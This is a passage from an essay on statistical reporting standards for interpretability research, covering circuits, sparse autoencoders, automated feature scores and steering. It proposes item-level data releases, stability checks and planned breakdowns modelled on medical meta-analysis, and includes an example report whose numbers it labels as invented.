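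No paper can print every combination, which is one reason to release the individual results. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, argue that aggregate metrics and a lack of access to results limit people's understanding of AI systems. According to the Santa Fe Institute, one of their recommendations is to release a model's result on every test instance so that outside researchers can do further analyses. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes a similar argument and shows that such releases are practical by presenting an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 benchmark items.

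Individual results can also show patterns that group averages hide. Deeks and colleagues give the example of a treatment that works much better in younger patients. If the average age is 40 in every trial, comparing the trials' averages will not show this. Similarly, a circuit might do worse on rare names. If every template uses the same mix of names, the template averages will look alike, and only the scores on individual prompts can show the problem.

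### The Stability Check for feature scores

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a test for automated interpretability scores, to run before anyone uses them to compare SAE designs. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times and change one part of the procedure. The default is to draw new example passages, because this is cheap and often causes the most instability. They then calculate two numbers:

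| Measure | Passes if | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| ICC | at least 0.5 | the scores of individual features are unreliable |
| Overlap of the top-scoring features between runs | at least twice chance | the choice of top features is close to random |

None of the four scores in their own experiments would pass the ICC test for new draws, where the highest ICC was 0.35. Comparing the descriptions can't replace comparing the scores, because descriptions from different runs stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

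The threshold for overlap is very low. With 239 features, two top-ten lists reach twice the overlap expected by chance if they share about 0.8 features on average. A researcher who wants to steer a model with the ten best features would need far more overlap. Van der Ben and colleagues call passing both tests a minimum condition and add that stable scores may still fail to measure interpretability.

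Their reporting checklist has five fields:

- the corpus, with its name, size and domain
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer model
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist covers the corpus, the draws and the explainer, but not the wording of the descriptions, which the study also varied. It also omits the scorer model, which the study kept the same, although earlier work found that it matters. The rule for dead and rarely active features is missing too, and that rule can change which of two SAEs has the higher mean.

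### Resampling and worst cases for circuits

Méloux and colleagues recommend that circuit researchers repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and report the average Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting circuits, along with the coefficient of variation (standard deviation ÷ mean) of the circuit error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges.

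The average in their own experiments was 0.561, so many published circuits would probably not meet the threshold. But the index was 0.790 when they drew new datasets from the same source instead of resampling one dataset, so the threshold is meaningful only if the resampling method is stated. It is also coarse for small circuits. Two ten-edge circuits that share nine edges have an index of 0.82, and two that share eight have an index of 0.67.

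The coefficient of variation can make good circuits look unstable. A circuit error of 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points gives a coefficient of 0.125, while an error of 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point gives 0.5. Reporting the mean and the standard deviation separately avoids this.

Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to vary the search settings and the strength of the ablation, and to report when a circuit appears only under particular settings. Medical reviewers call this a sensitivity analysis, and under PRISMA they report the results of every such analysis they run.

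The request from Miller and colleagues for both average and worst-case performance concerns the spread across prompts. They also ask for a precise description of the test, and they list six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the parts, such as attention heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate whole parts or the connections between them
- the replacement value
- the token positions
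- whether to remove information from a normal prompt or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

Each of the seven earlier studies in the comparison made a different combination of the six choices. Smaller details also matter, since the score of the indirect object circuit rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages for mean ablation.

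### A proposed minimum standard

The table below combines these recommendations with the failures that averages have hidden in published results. It is a proposal, not an established standard.

| | Formula and weights | Unit | Breakdown | Spread | Data to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | ratio of means (weighted by the full model's logit difference) and absolute-gap score | prompt | template; variants such as name order; prompts the model gets right and wrong | tau and prediction interval across templates; 95th percentile of the gap; Jaccard index over 100 resamples | both logit differences for each prompt; edge scores for each prompt |
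| SAEs | mean increase in loss (equal weights); FVU (weighted by squared distance from the average activation) | token | token frequency; position; type of text | percentiles of L0 and of the error per token | loss with and without the SAE, error, squared distance and L0 for each token |
| Automated feature scores | mean over live features, with equal weights and with frequency weights | feature | rare, common and dense features; share of features that are dead or too rare to test | standard deviation across features; ICC and top-ten overlap over five draws | description, frequency and score of each feature in every draw |
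| Steering | mean effect at a stated strength, with each concept weighted equally | prompt | concept; answer label; what the model does without steering | share of prompts that move the wrong way; share whose answer changes, in each direction; tau across concepts | score of each prompt at every strength, including zero |

For all four rows, researchers should report each model separately, since most papers test too few models to estimate the variation between models. They should also say how they chose the prompts, concepts or features, because a prediction interval applies only to new units of the same kind.

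The formula has its own column because Shanklin and colleagues treat the rule for combining measurements as part of what faithfulness means in a given evaluation, so a reported "faithfulness of 87%" is incompletely defined without that rule.

For circuits, the right way to resample depends on the paper's claim. If researchers resample single prompts, nearly every template stays in each sample, so the Jaccard index is weak evidence of how the circuit would change with new wordings. Resampling whole templates tests that directly.

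### An example report

This is what the circuit row could look like in a paper on the indirect object task. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Circuit | 1,000 edges, found with EAP-IG; edge scores averaged over 1,000 prompts from 10 templates |
| Test data | 20 other templates, each in both name orders, with 50 prompts per combination (2,000 in total) |
| Ablation | every edge outside the circuit, at all token positions, takes its value from a prompt with three different names |
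| Ratio of means | 2.91 ÷ 3.50 = 83%; 95% confidence interval across templates 78% to 88% |
| Absolute-gap score | 1 − 0.85 ÷ 3.51 = 76% |
| Name order (planned) | ABBA 2.40 ÷ 3.20 = 75%; BABA 3.42 ÷ 3.80 = 90%; difference within templates 15 points, 95% interval 9 to 21, p < 0.001 |
| Right and wrong answers (planned) | same answer as the model on 1,925 of the 1,980 prompts the model gets right (97%) and on 5 of the 20 it gets wrong (25%) |
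| Spread across templates | tau 10 points; prediction interval for a new template 62% to 104% |
| Large misses | 95th percentile of the gap 2.1 logits; different answer on 70 of 2,000 prompts (3.5%) |
| Stability of the search | 100 resamples of prompts: Jaccard index 0.66, circuit error 4.1% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points; 100 resamples of templates: Jaccard index 0.54 |
| Exploratory | templates that mention a place scored 9 points lower; noticed after seeing the results and not yet retested |
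| Data | one file with both logit differences, the template and the name order for each prompt; one file with the edge scores |

The template figures come from the 20 template scores, which have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, so tau is √(10² − 2.5²), or 9.7 points. The standard error of the mean is 10 ÷ √20, or 2.2 points, and multiplying it by 2.09 (the t-value for 20 templates) gives the confidence interval of about 5 points either way.

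The full report shows that the circuit loses a quarter of the model's preference on ABBA prompts and usually gives the right answer where the model gives the wrong one. A search on another sample of the same prompts would keep about 80% of the edges. A paper that reported only the 83% would suggest a good circuit with one modest flaw. The circuit can still be useful despite these findings, but anyone planning to edit its 1,000 edges would want to know about them.

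### Small groups give noisy scores

The more finely researchers divide their data, the fewer prompts each group has, and some groups will look bad by chance. This especially affects worst-case reporting. If 20 templates all have the same true score and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest measured score will on average be about 9 points below the mean. A report of the worst template should include its standard error and the number of templates. Better still, researchers can measure the worst template again on new prompts.

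A noise floor like the one Rai and colleagues used for their transfer tests prevents readers from taking small differences seriously. Partial pooling goes further and moves each group's score towards the overall mean, by an amount that depends on how noisy the score is:

> adjusted score = overall mean + B × (group score − overall mean), where B = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

Suppose the overall mean is 83%, tau is 10 points and one template scores 43%. If that score has a standard error of 20 points, B is 0.2 and the adjusted score is 75%. If the standard error is 3 points, B is 0.92 and the adjusted score is 46%. The method treats most of the template's 40-point gap from the mean as noise in the first case and as real in the second.

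Partial pooling assumes that the groups come from one common distribution, so it can hide a real difference in a group with little data. Researchers should publish the unadjusted scores as well. Méloux and colleagues suggest using this kind of shrinkage instead of the plain mean when a search averages edge scores over prompts.

A test on a small group of prompts can easily miss rare failures. If a steering vector causes no harmful answers on 10 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts without a failure.

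### Many breakdowns invite selective reporting

With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers could present such a comparison as a discovery, or report only the breakdowns in which their method looks consistent.

The medical rules deal with this fairly well. Before seeing any scores, researchers choose a few groupings, give a reason for each one and state which group they expect to do worse. They then publish all the results. Deeks and colleagues suggest adjusting for multiple comparisons when there are more than one or two characteristics. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025 with 20 tests. The example report has two planned breakdowns, so its threshold would be 0.025, and the p-value for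 the difference between name orders is well below that.

Researchers can plan their breakdowns in advance and still look for unexpected patterns. Several of the most informative splits in circuit research, such as the clusters that Franco and colleagues found, came from examining the data. Deeks and colleagues accept unplanned analyses if reviewers label them as unplanned. Interpretability researchers can also write new prompts and test the pattern again within days, which is rarely possible in medicine. The new prompts need new templates, or the test will only confirm that the pattern holds for the old ones.

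Readers can't easily verify that a team planned its breakdowns without knowing what they would show, because a team working on a well-known task has usually seen earlier results. Deeks and colleagues note that medical reviewers have the same problem. A public, dated plan would help, but releasing the individual scores is probably the stronger safeguard, because readers can then try the breakdowns the paper left out.

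### Compute and space

Researchers already compute most of the scores in the proposed standard when they calculate the mean, and saving them takes little storage. Five numbers for each of the 410,000 tokens in *SAEBench*'s loss test would take about 8 megabytes, and scores for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 130 megabytes.

Saving each prompt's edge scores also greatly reduces the compute needed for the bootstrap. With methods such as EAP-IG, each resample requires only a new average of the saved scores, not another search. Measuring the error of the 100 resulting circuits still requires running the model, though a few hundred prompts may be enough. Methods that learn which edges to remove, such as UGS, have no separate score for each prompt, so every resample needs a complete search. A team may have enough compute for only five or ten resamples with these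 methods, and the paper should report the number.

The Stability Check costs more because each new draw requires another set of descriptions and judgements from language models. A team that scores 1,000 features could repeat the process four more times for 250 of them, which would double the cost.

Space in the paper is a smaller problem. The example report fits in one table, and its main result fits in one sentence of the abstract: the circuit preserves 83% of the model's preference on average, 75% on ABBA prompts and 90% on BABA prompts, and the likely range for a new template is 62% to 104%.

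### Fixed thresholds

An ICC of 0.49 is not meaningfully different from one of 0.51, and the same value can be good or bad depending on the use. Cochrane's mandatory standards require reviewers to avoid simple thresholds for heterogeneity, since measures such as I-squared are very uncertain when there are few studies. In interpretability, Méloux and colleagues say that principled thresholds need wider discussion, and van der Ben and colleagues accept that a lower ICC can be adequate for some applications.

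Thresholds still have the advantage that researchers who fix them in advance can't decide after seeing the results that an overlap of 0.6 is good enough. A reasonable compromise is to publish the value with its confidence interval and a baseline, such as the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same data, and to treat a missed threshold as a reason for a warning instead of a rejection.

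The best thresholds depend on the intended use. Someone who wants to study ten features by hand might need eight of them to reappear in a second draw. Someone comparing only the mean scores of two SAEs needs the difference between the means to stay the same across draws, but individual features can change rank.

### When a single mean is enough

A mean is enough when the claim is about a total or an average over a stated population, such as the extra loss an SAE causes on a particular corpus. It is also enough for routine development decisions, such as choosing a learning rate.

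For other claims, Deeks and colleagues say it may be better to present only the overall result if the difference between subgroups wouldn't lead to different recommendations. To apply this to a circuit, researchers would first decide how large a difference would matter, for example 5 points of faithfulness. If the estimated difference between name orders is 1 point with a 95% interval from −1 to 3, one mean describes both orders well. If the interval runs from −10 to 12, the data are too weak to show that the orders are alike, and the paper should give both scores.
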